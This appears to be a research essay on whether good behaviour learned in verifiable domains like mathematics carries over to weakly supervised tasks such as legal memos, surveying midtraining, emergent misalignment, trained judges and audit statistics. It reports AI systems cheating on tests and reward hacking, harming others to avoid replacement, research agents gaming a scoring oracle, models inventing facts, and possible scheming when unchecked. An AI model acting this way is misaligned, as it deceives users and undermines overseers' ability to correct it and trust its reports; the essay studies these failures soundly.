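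Cheating on impossible coding tasks is a stronger case. The score on answers without refusals rose from 0.145 to 0.364, and the model refused less often. But in a separate test with impossible coding tasks, the two models had similar rates of misconduct (49.7% and 47.3%), so even this result needs repeating.

### Documents about good behaviour

If models revert to their pretraining prior, a developer could try to improve that prior. One way is midtraining, a stage between pretraining and fine-tuning in which the developer trains the model on more documents about chosen subjects. Experiments with documents about AI behaviour have produced opposite results.

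In March 2026, OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reported a largely negative result. The researchers took a model about the size of o4-mini and trained one copy on 230,000 documents (roughly 340 million tokens) about AIs that choose to behave well. They trained a second copy on as many documents about AIs that choose to behave badly, and gave a third copy neither set. They then put all three through fine-tuning and RLVR on mathematics, code and other reasoning questions, with no safety training.

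On multiple-choice questions close to the documents, the three models ranked as expected. On more realistic chat tests, the model trained on examples of good AIs and the one trained on examples of bad AIs scored about the same in most cases, and both did at least as well as the third. In one test of concern for human well-being, the model trained on bad examples did better than the one trained on good examples. On tests of agents, average scores did not differ significantly.

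The same experiment bears on the question that Kutasov and colleagues left open. During reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks, scores improved on every chat test except blackmail, although none of the rewards concerned safety. Accurate rewards for mathematics and code therefore don't necessarily worsen behavior elsewhere. It is less clear that they improve it, because a model that reasons better may only be better at working out which responses score well, or at recognizing that it is being tested. OpenAI did not check whether the model recognized the tests.

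Two months later, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, reported a large positive effect. A model spec describes how a developer wants its model to behave. The researchers wrote one that discussed self-preservation, including why fear of being shut down can distort judgement. They trained models on 41 million tokens of documents about this spec, then fine-tuned them on simple conversations that followed it. In tests where an agent could do harm to avoid being replaced, misconduct fell from 68% to 5% for Qwen2.5-32B and from 54% to 7% for Qwen3-32B. Fine-tuning on conversations with written-out reasoning, but without the documents, left misconduct at 48% and 14%, respectively.

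OpenAI used about eight times as many tokens, so the amount of text can't explain the difference. Three other differences probably matter more:

- Li, Wichers and colleagues followed the documents with conversations that demonstrated the same principles, and neither stage came close to the combined result by itself. OpenAI followed them with training on reasoning tasks and deliberately left out safety training.
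- The successful documents explained principles for the model's own behaviour. OpenAI's told stories and reported cases about other AIs.
- The spec dealt directly with self-preservation, which the tests measured. OpenAI's tests covered a wider range of conduct.

Nobody has varied these one at a time. The first seems the most likely to matter, because Kutasov and colleagues also succeeded when they combined documents with other training. In their largest experiment with documents about Claude's constitution and positive stories, followed by chat fine-tuning, blackmail fell from 65% to 19%. In a separate test, the benefit of such documents lasted through reinforcement learning, but that training again used harmlessness tasks. It is unknown whether the benefit would last through a long run of mathematics rewards.

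Li, Wichers and colleagues also compared a spec of only five rules with two longer versions of equal length, one that explained the values behind the rules and one that added more detailed rules. Both additions reduced misconduct, but explanations did more to stop models from reinterpreting a safety rule as an excuse for harm. In Qwen2.5-32B, the rate of such reinterpretation fell from 20% to 2% with the explanations and to 12% with the extra rules.

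### Narrow misconduct that spreads

Training a model on a narrow kind of bad behaviour can also produce broad and often worse behaviour, which is called emergent misalignment. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on programming tasks in which the assistant wrote insecure code without telling the user. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) recounts that the resulting model praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code.

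One control experiment suggested that the model had learned something about the assistant's character. When users asked for the same insecure code for a legitimate reason, such as teaching a security class, training on it didn't produce broad misconduct in the standard tests. Betley and colleagues proposed that, given an innocent explanation, the code no longer implied a malicious assistant.

Those models learned by imitation, but emergent misalignment can also follow reward hacking in reinforcement learning, which is closer to the developer's situation. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) built an open version of such an experiment with Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. They gave the model 103 programming problems with incorrect tests, so that it could usually pass only by cheating, and hinted at ways to cheat in the system prompt. As the model learned to cheat, its misconduct also rose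 in unrelated scenarios, such as one where it could frame a colleague for a legal violation. There was no such rise in runs where the model never learned to cheat. In the July experiment, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS learned to cheat but showed almost no broad misalignment, so the effect depends on the model or the training.

Jose and Stastny tried two ways to contain the spread. In the first, called inoculation prompting, the training prompt said that cheating was acceptable in this case. The model still learned to cheat, but its misconduct elsewhere stayed close to that of models that had not. (They note that another replication found no benefit from this technique.)

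The second was to change the model's beliefs beforehand. The researchers trained it on about 56,000 documents that described reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find flaws. The model then spoke favourably of reward hacking, even when challenged, and judged its own cheating less harshly. After it learned to cheat, however, its misconduct spread more than it had without the documents. Its overall misconduct score was between 0.37 and 0.55 in different runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36.

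Documents could steer the outcome when they created a link the model didn't already have. In another experiment, the documents described reward hackers as preferring consequentialist ethics, which judges actions by their results. After learning to cheat, the model gave significantly more consequentialist answers to moral questions. Jose and Stastny conclude that documents on this scale can add an association but can't reliably override a strong one from pretraining, such as the link between cheating and bad character. They tested one model in one environment, and a larger or better-designed set of documents might have a stronger effect.

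### Misconduct that depends on the context

A model can pass the usual tests for emergent misalignment and still give misaligned answers in other contexts, which Dubiński and colleagues call conditional misalignment. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on a mix of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations. On standard questions, it gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time, even when the mix was 90% insecure code. When they asked the same questions with a system prompt telling the model to format its answer as a Python string, the rate was 22.3% with only 20% insecure code in the mix.

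The topic of a prompt can also trigger misaligned behavior. GPT-4o was trained on recipes, 20% of which were for poisonous fish dishes while the rest were safe. It then behaved well when a user was bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the user was bored on a fishing trip.

Further good training reduced the problem but did not quite remove it. After fine-tuning on insecure code and then on 10,000 good conversations, models gave misaligned answers 0.41% of the time with the Python prompt, about ten times the rate without it. The reassuring result about teaching a security class was also incomplete, because GPT-4.1 models trained on that data gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time when the question mentioned preparing material for a class.

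Most of these models were trained to imitate other models' text. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on its own false answers to trivia questions, with a prompt that excused the false answers. When later given the same prompt, it gave misaligned answers 11.6% of the time, compared with 21.6% when it was trained on another model's false answers. Reinforcement learning also trains a model on its own text, so any misalignment it ties to a particular prompt may be milder too. However, training on a model's own answers did not reduce the effect in every model they tested.

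The developer's training could produce a similar split. Suppose the model learned to bluff in mathematics and to be candid in chat. It might be candid in an ordinary memo because the task resembles chat, but bluff in a memo that calculates damages for breach of the non-compete clause because that task resembles mathematics. Testing only ordinary memos would not reveal the bluffing.

### What predicts how far a trait spreads

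Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, found that misconduct spreads mostly to prompts that the original model already represents as similar to the training data. They recorded the model's internal activations for each training prompt, before any harmful fine-tuning, and averaged them to find the centre $\mu$. The distance of a new prompt with activations $h(x)$ from the centre is

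$$d(x)=1-\cos\big(h(x),\mu\big)$$

After fine-tuning, the models' answers to 822 prompts from real chatbot users were scored for harmfulness. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, the rank correlation between distance and harmfulness averaged −0.73, so closer prompts tended to get more harmful answers. For the original models, it averaged only −0.07.

The method probably looks more accurate than it would be in use. The researchers grouped prompts and averaged their scores, which smooths out individual variation. They also reported the network layer that gave the best correlation, although many other layers worked too. With three of the four datasets, nearby prompts also tended to be more open-ended, which may leave more room for a harmful answer. This was not a serious problem for the insecure code. All the fine-tuning used imitation.

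The form of the training data mattered as well as its content. When Li, Dai and colleagues rewrote bad medical advice as programming exercises with the same meaning, or insecure code as advice, misconduct on the standard questions fell by about half on average. This is mildly reassuring about shortcuts learned in mathematics, which may spread less to memos because proofs and memos differ so much in form. But that difference could also keep good habits from spreading.

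A second predictor uses behaviour alone. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, extended accuracy on the line, Miller and colleagues' finding from image recognition, to what they call personas, meaning consistent patterns of behaviour such as giving unsafe advice or flattering the user. If $p_{\text{in}}$ is the share of responses that show the persona in the training domain and $p_{\text{out}}$ is the share in another domain, then

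$$\Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{out}})\approx\alpha+\beta\,\Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{in}})$$

Suppose $\alpha=-0.5$ and $\beta=0.6$, which are invented values. A model that gives unsafe advice on 50% of medical questions would do so on about 31% of questions in the other domain. If the medical rate were 90%, the predicted rate in the other domain would be about 61%.

Mukherjee and colleagues fine-tuned five models in many different ways. For models trained on unsafe medical advice, a line based on how much of that trait they learned explained 97% of the variation in their unsafe advice about do-it-yourself projects. Changing the learning rate, the length of training or the usual safeguards against overfitting mostly moved models along this line, so when the trait spread less, it was mainly because the model had learned less of it.

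The line predicted less well for models that weren't used to fit it, explaining a median of 67% of the variation for unsafe advice and 94% for flattery. Training only the last three layers gave a flatter line for unsafe advice than training only the first three (a slope of 0.37 instead of 0.63, from medicine to do-it-yourself). The choice of layers made little difference for flattery. Models that learned to flatter users asking for legal advice flattered users asking about finance, security or sport at about the same rate.

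All these domains involve giving advice, and every model learned the trait by imitation. To fit a line relating mathematics to memos, the developer would need a trait that someone can score in both, such as asserting a step without support. A mathematician could count unsupported steps in the model's proofs, and a lawyer could count them in its memos. The developer would need scores from several versions of the model to fit the line, and nobody has shown that such a line exists for domains so far apart.

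### Values or a behavioural style

A model that values candour would tell the client about a gap when the client needs to know, however the question is worded. A model with a cautious style might add caveats, refuse more often and discuss ethics, because those features usually accompany good answers. Both models would do well on many of the tests above.

In several results, what carried over looks more like style than values. In OpenAI's experiment, the improvements on deception and scheming vanished when neither model refused. Claude's behaviour varied with the name in the prompt, and GPT-4o's varied with a request for a Python string. Neither detail should matter to a model that values honesty. Jose and Stastny's model expressed a belief that didn't control what it learned next. Kutasov and colleagues found that models gave different answers when asked what Claude thinks and what they themselves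 think.

Other results are hard to explain by style. Doctors' caution has little in common with honest programming, yet training on health conversations reduced cheating in code. Li, Wichers and colleagues provide clearer evidence. They fine-tuned two models on the same statements of preference about cheese, such as liking cream cheese more than Brie. One model had first been trained on documents that attributed these preferences to a liking for affordable things, and the other on documents that attributed them to pro-American values. After fine-tuning, the first model preferred affordable art and transport, while the second took more pro-American political positions. The style of the cheese statements can't explain this difference, because both models were fine-tuned on the same ones. However, the documents described the values explicitly, and the model did not have to give anything up to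 prefer cheap cheese.

Del Pinal, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Alignment and the Projectability of Ethical Personas*, found something similar with ethical theories. They trained versions of a seven-billion-parameter model to handle one kind of harmful request, such as requests for help with harassment. Each version learned from answers revised under one of four constitutions. Safety improved on other kinds of request too, and the models took on the outlook of their constitution. A version trained on consequentialist answers, for instance, agreed more with consequentialist statements than with statements about absolute duties. But agreeing with a statement is weak evidence of holding the value it expresses, as Jose and Stastny's experiment shows.

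The evidence indicates that training can affect some kinds of misconduct more than others, rather than turning a single good or bad character up or down. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, measured eight kinds of misconduct in 104 fine-tuned models. Among pairs of models with the same score on the standard questions, 68% differed by more than 0.20 on at least one kind, on a scale where 1 is the worst possible change. Training on one set of bad answers to mathematics problems left the standard score at zero but raised deception by 0.31 on average. Some of that increase could be lost ability, because the deception test compares answers with a reference.

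In OpenAI's comparison of 13 models, Jagadeesh and colleagues also found that scores on 33 alignment evaluations were only weakly correlated (0.107 on average), although a common factor explained more of the variation than chance would.

What carries over therefore seems to be a collection of dispositions, broader than the training task but still tied to particular contexts. Some of them may deserve to be called values. The developer could find out more by changing the facts while keeping the style of the question fixed. A lawyer could prepare pairs of research files on the non-compete clause that are identical, except that one includes a decision from the manager's new state and the other doesn't. The useful measure is

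$$D=P(\text{admits a gap}\mid\text{gap})-P(\text{admits a gap}\mid\text{no gap})$$

A model that reports a missing decision in 80% of the files with a gap and 75% of those without one has $D=0.05$, so it is mostly hedging. If it did so in only 5% of the files without a gap, $D$ would be 0.75. $D$ is calculated the same way as $J$ for a verifier. A high $D$ also requires the skill to notice the gap, so a low $D$ doesn't prove that the model is indifferent to candour. Asking the model separately whether the file contains such a decision would help distinguish indifference from a lack of skill.

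The developer could then give the model a reason to be less candid, for example by having the client ask for a confident memo without qualifications, and repeat the test in different formats. If $D$ falls sharply when the same question is posed as an agent task or a request for a damages calculation, the disposition depends on the format.

Another approach is to train on one value at a time. *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations* (2026) defines a matrix whose entries $G(v_1,v_2)$ measure how much training on value $v_1$ changes a model's adherence to value $v_2$. If training on candour raised every desirable trait equally, the model might just have become more like a generic well-behaved assistant. A larger effect on candour, especially where candour conflicts with pleasing the client, would be better evidence that the model had learned candour itself.

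## Whether a trained judge can extend the strong signal

So far the developer has relied on the model to carry good habits from mathematics into law. The developer could instead train a judge on tasks where the truth is known, then use the judge's scores to reward the model on tasks where the truth is unknown. The judge, rather than the model, would then have to generalize.

### The loop and its weak points

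For the memos, the loop would work like this:

1. The model writes many solutions to mathematics problems, and a program labels each one right or wrong by comparing it with the answer key.
2. The developer trains a judge to predict those labels without seeing the key.
3. The model writes eight memos about the non-compete clause, and the judge scores them.
4. GRPO makes the high-scoring memos more likely.
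5. The developer updates the judge on the model's latest mathematics solutions, and the loop repeats from step 3.

Unlike the script, the judge can give different scores to memos that pass, so the training signal does not vanish once the model has learned the format. The quality of that signal depends on what the judge learned in step 2. Sound reasoning predicts a correct answer, but a fluent, confident style might too. Even a judge that learned to check reasoning may miss a citation to an overruled case. Step 4 then rewards the model for writing memos that the judge overrates. Step 5 doesn't fix this, because nobody labels the memos. The judge could make the same legal mistake in every round while its accuracy in mathematics stayed high.

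### Moving a judge to a new domain

In *Generalization Analogies (GENIES)*, Clymer, Baker and colleagues (2023) tested how well judges trained on one kind of task work on another. They built 69 pairs of training and test sets. The judges were reward models that choose between two responses, so guessing scores 50%. After training on Python programming tasks, a 30-billion-parameter LLaMA model scored 84% on questions about US history.

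The researchers attributed this result to the judge favoring probable text, rather than to an abstract grasp of what a good response is. They compared the trained judge with an untrained baseline that picks whichever response the language model assigns a higher probability. Across all the test sets, the judge agreed with this baseline on 70% of examples and with the correct labels on only 66%. Good answers are usually also probable text, which hides the problem. When the researchers wrote examples in which the better response was the less probable one, the judges often failed. Some preferred a response that openly disobeyed an instruction if the prompt offered $100 for disobeying. Larger models did better on ordinary changes of subject, but on average they did no better on these trick examples.

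Clymer and colleagues then collected 15 of the hardest moves into a benchmark and tried seven training methods. Even the best one scored near or below chance on 6 of the 15. They had picked these moves because ordinary fine-tuning did badly on them, so the failure rate says little about a typical change of domain. One of the 15 is uncomfortably close to the developer's case, though. It takes a judge trained on mathematics and asks which of two comments in an online debate forum got more votes. (The labels there are also hard for people. An undergraduate who checked a sample agreed with only 61% of them.)

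### Learning from a weaker teacher

Suppose the developer can afford some legal labels, but only from a paralegal who is often wrong. A strong model trained on those labels might copy the paralegal's mistakes, or it might work out what the paralegal was trying to do and do it better. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, studied this question at OpenAI with a small model in the paralegal's place. They trained the small model on correct labels, had it label new examples, and trained a larger model on its output. For comparison, they also trained the larger model on correct labels, which gives a ceiling. Their measure is the performance gap recovered:

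$$\mathrm{PGR}=\frac{\text{weak-to-strong}-\text{weak}}{\text{strong ceiling}-\text{weak}}$$

If the teacher scores 60%, the student trained on its labels scores 75%, and the same student trained on correct labels would score 90%, then the PGR is 15/30, or 0.5.

Burns and colleagues typically got about that value when a GPT-2-level model taught GPT-4 to do standard language tasks. They also tried rewarding the student for confidence in its own answers, even where it disagreed with the teacher. With the smallest teacher and largest student, this raised the median PGR from about 0.25 to nearly 0.8. But on the task that matters most here, predicting which chatbot response people prefer, students usually recovered only about 10% of the gap and almost never more than 20%.

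Later work is mixed. *Co-Supervised Learning* (2024) reports that in image recognition the PGR falls steadily as the gap between teacher and student widens. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) derives error bounds that depend heavily on the teacher's quality, and warns against training the student for too long on weak labels.

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (2026), Wen, Qiu and colleagues set nine Claude agents to work on the problem, using a dataset of chat preferences. Two of the human researchers had already spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, at a cost of about $18,000.

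I would put less weight on the 0.97 than on what happened next.

The agents could submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked, so selection on the test set may have inflated the figure. Some also cheated, for example by changing one prediction at a time and inferring the correct label from the change in score. The researchers then tried two of the agents' ideas on new datasets. The best one worked for checking both mathematics and code, while the other failed on code. In a third test, with Claude Sonnet 4 and Anthropic's production training system, one of the leading ideas gained half a point, which is within the noise. Wen and colleagues suspect that they drew out the larger model's preferences badly, so the method may still work at that scale, though nobody has shown this.

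### From easy problems to hard ones

A judge trained on easier problems can also be used on harder ones in the same subject. *Easy-to-Hard Generalization* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2024) trained judges on competition problems of difficulty levels 1 to 3, then used them on levels 4 and 5 with the answers withheld.

The judges were good at choosing among finished solutions. A 34-billion-parameter model solved 52.5% of a test set covering all five levels when a judge re-ranked 1,024 attempts per problem. A plain majority vote among 256 attempts reached at most 46.0%. Using the judge as a reward during training helped much less. The table shows how a seven-billion-parameter model did on the hard problems, starting from two sets of example solutions.

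| Training | Hard problems solved, first set | Hard problems solved, second set |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Imitating solutions to easy problems | 12.2% | 14.9% |
| Reinforcement learning on easy problems, rewarded by the answer key | 14.1% | 15.3% |
| Reinforcement learning on all problems, with the judge's rewards added | 14.9% | 16.0% |

The test has roughly 260 hard problems, so the last step amounts to about two problems. With a different training algorithm, adding the hard problems lowered the score from 16.0% to 10.7%.

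A developer could have the judge pick the best of sixteen memos instead of training the model on the judge's scores. Selection doesn't change the model, so it can't learn to exploit the judge, but enough memos will still include some that the judge overrates.

More recently, *Not All Reasoning Generalizes* (Pang and Wang, 2026) found that models trained on exact rewards also failed on harder problems, such as ones with more solutions, even though they solved the ordinary versions with the correct strategy. Training on one-to-one tasks, which make each derivation more certain, restored much of the lost accuracy, although those tasks were less similar to the test. So the kind of training problem may matter more than its similarity to the target.

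### Judges in current training

Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, used a version of the loop to train its Kimi K2 model. According to the *Kimi K2 Technical Report* (2025), the model acted as its own critic. Moonshot first taught it to judge responses by training it on a mixture of preference datasets. For open-ended requests, such as creative writing, the model then wrote several responses and compared them in pairs against written rubrics. Throughout reinforcement learning, Moonshot kept updating the critic on the model's new attempts at tasks with verifiable rewards. The report describes this as a transfer of objective signals into subjective judgement.

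That is almost exactly the developer's plan, and K2 shows that a large laboratory can carry it out. K2 is weaker evidence that the transfer works. The report's account of the critic does not compare it with one trained without the verifiable tasks, and judges trained on preferences alone already improve chat responses. The preference data and rubrics could therefore explain most of the benefit. Some of the rubrics are there to prevent reward hacking, so Moonshot did not rely on the verifiable tasks alone to keep the critic reliable.

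Another approach gives the judge an easier task. Su and colleagues trained a seven-billion-parameter generative verifier, a language model that estimates whether a response matches a reference answer. A model of the same size trained on the verifier's scores beat Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, which is ten times larger, by 8.6 points. The benefits also extended to seven benchmarks outside the training data. The verifier works across many subjects because its task hardly changes between them. Recognizing that two answers mean the same thing takes much less knowledge than deciding whether a legal conclusion is right.

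### Rewarding the probability of a reference answer

If a reference answer exists, the developer may not need a separate judge. *Reinforcing General Reasoning Without Verifiers* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents a method called VeriFree, in which the model writes its reasoning $z$ and an answer for a question $x$. The software then replaces the model's answer with the reference answer $y^*$ and uses the probability the model assigns to $y^*$, given $x$ and $z$, as the reward.

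The idea follows from ordinary RLVR. Suppose only one string counts as correct, so that an exact checker gives 1 for $y^*$ and 0 for anything else. Averaged over the answers the model might write after reasoning $z$, the reward is

$$\sum_y \pi(y\mid x,z)\,\mathbf 1\{y=y^*\}=\pi(y^*\mid x,z)$$

The two methods therefore have the same objective, but VeriFree's estimate is less noisy because it doesn't depend on which answer the model happened to write. If one line of reasoning makes the reference answer 80% likely and another makes it 10% likely, their rewards are 0.8 and 0.1.

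On the law questions in a broad multiple-choice test, an eight-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 31.4% before training, 35.4% after training with a learned verifier, and 37.3% after training with VeriFree. Zhou and colleagues trained only on questions whose reference answers were shorter than seven tokens.

The probability of a whole answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so one unexpected word can make a long answer's score very low. *RLPR* (Yu, Ji and colleagues, 2025) averages the token probabilities instead. In its example, two three-token answers have probabilities of 0.01, 0.7 and 0.9, and 0.05, 0.7 and 0.9. Their products differ fivefold (0.0063 and 0.0315), but their averages are nearly equal (0.54 and 0.55). The method also subtracts the score the reference answer gets without any reasoning, so that the model isn't rewarded for an answer it would have guessed anyway.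 A Qwen model trained this way averaged 53.6 over seven benchmarks, compared with 52.0 for a rival method that used a trained verifier and 49.4 for VeriFree in the paper's own rerun.

Neither method helps where nobody knows the answer. A lawyer could write a model memo as the reference, but a sound memo in different words might then get little reward. It would make more sense to have the lawyer answer short questions, such as which state's law governs the non-compete clause. Those questions would then join the richly supervised domain, but answering them would take the lawyer's time, and the memo's explanation and admission of gaps would remain as thinly supervised as before.

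### Does judging transfer better than doing?

The case for a trained judge rests on four claims:

- Judging work is easier than producing it.
- A judge trained where the truth is known learns what makes work good, and not just what good work tends to look like.
- The judge stays accurate as the work improves.
- A model trained on the judge's scores gets better at the task faster than it gets better at fooling the judge.

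The claim that judging is easier than solving has decent support. Sun and colleagues' judges handled hard problems better than their solvers did. Jan Leike, a co-author of both weak-to-strong studies, gives a rough estimate for people in *Combining weak-to-strong generalization with scalable oversight*. He puts the gap between what hired workers could write and what they could evaluate for InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained to follow instructions, as equivalent to roughly 100 to 1,000 times as much pretraining compute. The claim holds only partly in law. A judge can quickly check a quotation against the case it comes from, but to notice that a memo has missed a decision from the manager's new state, the judge has to redo much of the research.

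The GENIES results are strong evidence against the claim about what judges learn. A judge can score 84% in a distant subject and still rely on the wrong cue. More varied training might help, but accurate labels from mathematics alone can't rule out every cue that happens to work in mathematics.

There is less evidence on whether judges stay accurate as the work they grade improves. In the measurement described earlier, a judge without reference answers accepted far more of the bad responses when they came from strong models. GENIES included three tests in which a judge learned from poor responses and then graded better ones, and one of these was hard enough to enter the final benchmark. Sun and colleagues, however, found that a 7-billion-parameter judge could improve the choices of a 34-billion-parameter solver. All of these studies compare fixed sets of outputs, so they don't show how a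 judge's accuracy changes as a model trains against it.

Developers of AI agents already prepare for judges to fall behind the agents they score. *When the Critic Falls Behind* (2026) describes a system that finds rubric criteria that apply to nearly every run, and therefore no longer separate good runs from bad, and has a model write sharper ones. *SkillCoach* (2026) accepts a revised rubric only if the score from a hard verifier does not drop. Both repairs depend on knowing which runs really succeeded. The developer knows this for mathematics but not for the memos, so a rubric for memos could become outdated without any such warning. *When Does Critique Improve AI-Assisted Theoretical Physics?* (2026) has the same limitation because it scores a critic model using reference solutions. Open problems would require a substitute, such as simulations or expert review.

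Burns and colleagues never trained a model against their judges, so their results don't show whether a model would learn the task or learn to fool the judge. Leike calls robustness to such training an important open question. Sun and colleagues did train against their judges, with gains of a point or so and one clear loss. Clymer and colleagues note that a judge used as a reward has to be right in the worst case, not just on average.

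The argument that a trained judge can extend the strong signal is strongest when the judge is trained on easy mathematics and used on harder mathematics. But the developer needs a judge trained on mathematics to work on law, where the evidence is weakest.

### Helping people supply the labels

Leike proposes combining judge generalization with scalable oversight, which gives people tools to evaluate work they couldn't evaluate well alone. An AI assistant might point out flaws, two models might debate the answer, or a person might split a task into parts that are easier to check. With this help, people label as much as they can. The strongest available model learns to judge from their labels, and its scores are used to train the model that does the work.

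Ansh, writing on the AI Alignment Forum, suggests having a rater compare two responses after reading a model's criticism of both, and record how confident they are in their choice. The judge would then train only on the confident choices. A lawyer could grade a few hundred of the memos with an assistant that looks up every citation and searches for missing cases, and the judge could grade the rest. The lawyer's grades would give the judge some accurate labels in law, so it would not have to generalize from mathematics alone.

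Ansh also questions ranking domains from easy to hard, because some difficult fields have good ways of checking the work. Cryptography, for example, may be as hard as AI safety research. He would rather train on a demanding field with strong supervision and hope the model generalizes to a similar field than train on easy tasks and hope it generalizes to hard ones. This favours demanding mathematics over school exercises as a source of labels. But he expects the approach to work between neighbouring fields, such as cryptography and another part of computer science, and thinks generalizing from cryptography to population ethics would be harder. Generalizing to a memo on employment law is probably somewhere between the two in difficulty.

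### What is true and what an evaluator would say

The main objection is that the judge may learn to predict the evaluator. Suppose the lawyer tends to accept a confident memo that relies on an overruled case. A judge trained on the lawyer's labels could learn to predict whether a memo is sound or whether the lawyer would call it sound, and the second fits the labels better. Burns and colleagues call this possibility the human simulator. They point out that with unlimited data, a student trained to match its teacher's labels should copy the teacher perfectly, giving a performance gap recovered (PGR) of zero.

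The experiments show that students copy some of their teacher's errors. When the gap between teacher and student was large, the student's true accuracy often rose at first and then fell as it learned those errors. Larger students copied fewer errors than smaller ones, which is encouraging, but this may not hold when the teachers are human. A language model has read an enormous amount of human writing, so it may predict a person's mistakes much more easily than a small neural network's.

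A judge trained on accurate mathematics labels may have learned to predict the answer key or to look for the truth, and both lead to the same verdicts in mathematics. The verdicts differ only where evaluators make mistakes. The developer could look for such cases by having lawyers grade some memos quickly and a second group grade the same memos with plenty of time. If the judge trains on the quick grades but still agrees with the careful ones where the two disagree, it has learned to do more than imitate the quick graders. This test can't detect mistakes that both groups make.

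The developer would have to trust the judge on those mistakes without being able to check it, which Leike calls a "leap of faith". He is reluctant to take it, partly because a very capable model might recognize when nobody can check its work and behave differently. Ansh similarly worries that a scheming model could distinguish test fields with known answers from the fields that matter. Leike thinks it is safer to use a judge trained this way as a second opinion on a model trained by other means. The developer would then train the model without rewards from the judge and have a lawyer read the memos that the judge scored unexpectedly low.

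## How to audit the weakly supervised domains

If the lawyer reads only the memos that a judge scored low, the developer will find faults but won't learn how common they are. Estimating that requires gold labels, which are trusted but expensive judgements of individual outputs, usually made by an expert. The memo domain starts with none, so the auditor has to create some and learn as much as possible from them.

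### Random samples of current work

The simplest audit has the lawyer grade a random sample of the memos that the current model writes for ordinary requests. Suppose the lawyer reads $n$ memos and finds no serious fault. If a share $p$ of all memos is faulty, a clean sample has probability $(1-p)^n$. The highest fault rate that remains plausible, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this probability 5%:

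$$(1-p)^n=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad p\approx\frac{-\ln 0.05}{n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

A sample of 100 memos with no faults shows only that the fault rate is probably below 3%. If 2% of memos rely on an overruled case, a sample of 100 has a 13% chance of containing none of them, because $0.98^{100}\approx0.13$. Reducing that chance to 5% takes a sample of 149. If a fault affects one memo in a thousand, reaching the same 5% takes about 3,000 memos, or 500 hours of reading at ten minutes each.

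These numbers are correct only if the lawyer notices every fault. If the lawyer notices only 70% of them, the bound after 100 clean memos is about 4.3%, and the chance of entirely missing a fault that occurs in 2% of memos rises to 24%. The developer can estimate the detection rate by mixing in memos with planted faults and counting how many the lawyer catches.

The memos also have to be independent. Suppose the 100 memos answer only ten client questions, and for some questions the model gets the governing law wrong in every memo. The sample then amounts to ten observations, and finding no failures rules out only failure rates above 26%. Grading one memo on each of 100 questions is better than grading ten memos on each of ten.

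A sample is evidence only about the model that produced it. In the toy model with temporary spillover, the memos improved and then got worse, so the developer has to sample again as training continues.

The lawyer should also know which faults to expect, which depend on what the training reward favours. Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, trained small models against two reward models, neither of which could verify facts. Between 41% and 66% of the gain in reward had no matching gain in quality, as measured by two stronger reward models. One of the training reward models favoured confident details. Models trained against it invented facts about nonexistent laws, studies and companies in 97–100% of probes, up from 83–95%. The other favoured displays of diligence. Models trained against it left 67–98% of factual questions unanswered, typically explaining how to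 look up the answer instead. A lawyer who counted only invented cases would have rated the second group highly, so the audit should also count memos that just tell the client how to research the question.

### Adding a judge's scores

Suppose the model has written 10,000 memos, and the lawyer has graded a random 200 of them and passed 156, or 78%. The margin of error is ±5.7 percentage points. A judge model can score all 10,000 cheaply, and it passes 90%. On the 200 memos that both have graded, the results are:

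| | Lawyer passes | Lawyer fails | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Judge passes | 152 | 28 | 180 |
| Judge fails | 4 | 16 | 20 |
| Total | 156 | 44 | 200 |

The judge is wrong on 32 memos, or 16%, and mostly in the generous direction. Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues published in *Science* in 2023, uses the small sample to measure this bias and subtract it. Let $f$ be the judge's verdict and $y$ the lawyer's, with 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. The estimate is

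$$\hat\theta=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}f_i+\frac1n\sum_{j=1}^{n}(y_j-f_j)=0.90+(0.78-0.90)=0.78$$

Its margin of error combines the uncertainty in the two averages:

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{\operatorname{Var}(f)}{N}+\frac{\operatorname{Var}(y-f)}{n}}=1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.09}{10{,}000}+\frac{0.1456}{200}}\approx0.053$$

The figure 0.1456 is the 16% error rate minus the square of the 12-point bias. The margin is ±5.3 points, barely better than the ±5.7 from the lawyer's grades alone. All 10,000 scores narrowed the margin about as much as 33 extra grades from the lawyer would have. Scoring a million more memos would hardly help, because nearly all the uncertainty comes from the 200 memos the lawyer graded.

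The judge's accuracy matters much more. If the judge passed 80% of memos and was wrong on only 4%, the margin would be ±2.9 points. The lawyer alone would have to grade about 800 memos to match that.

The correction is worth making even with a poor judge. Without it, the developer would report a pass rate of 90% ± 0.6 points, which is precise but wrong. *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) recommends accepting that judges are biased and correcting for the bias, and notes that extra judged examples reduce variance without adding bias.

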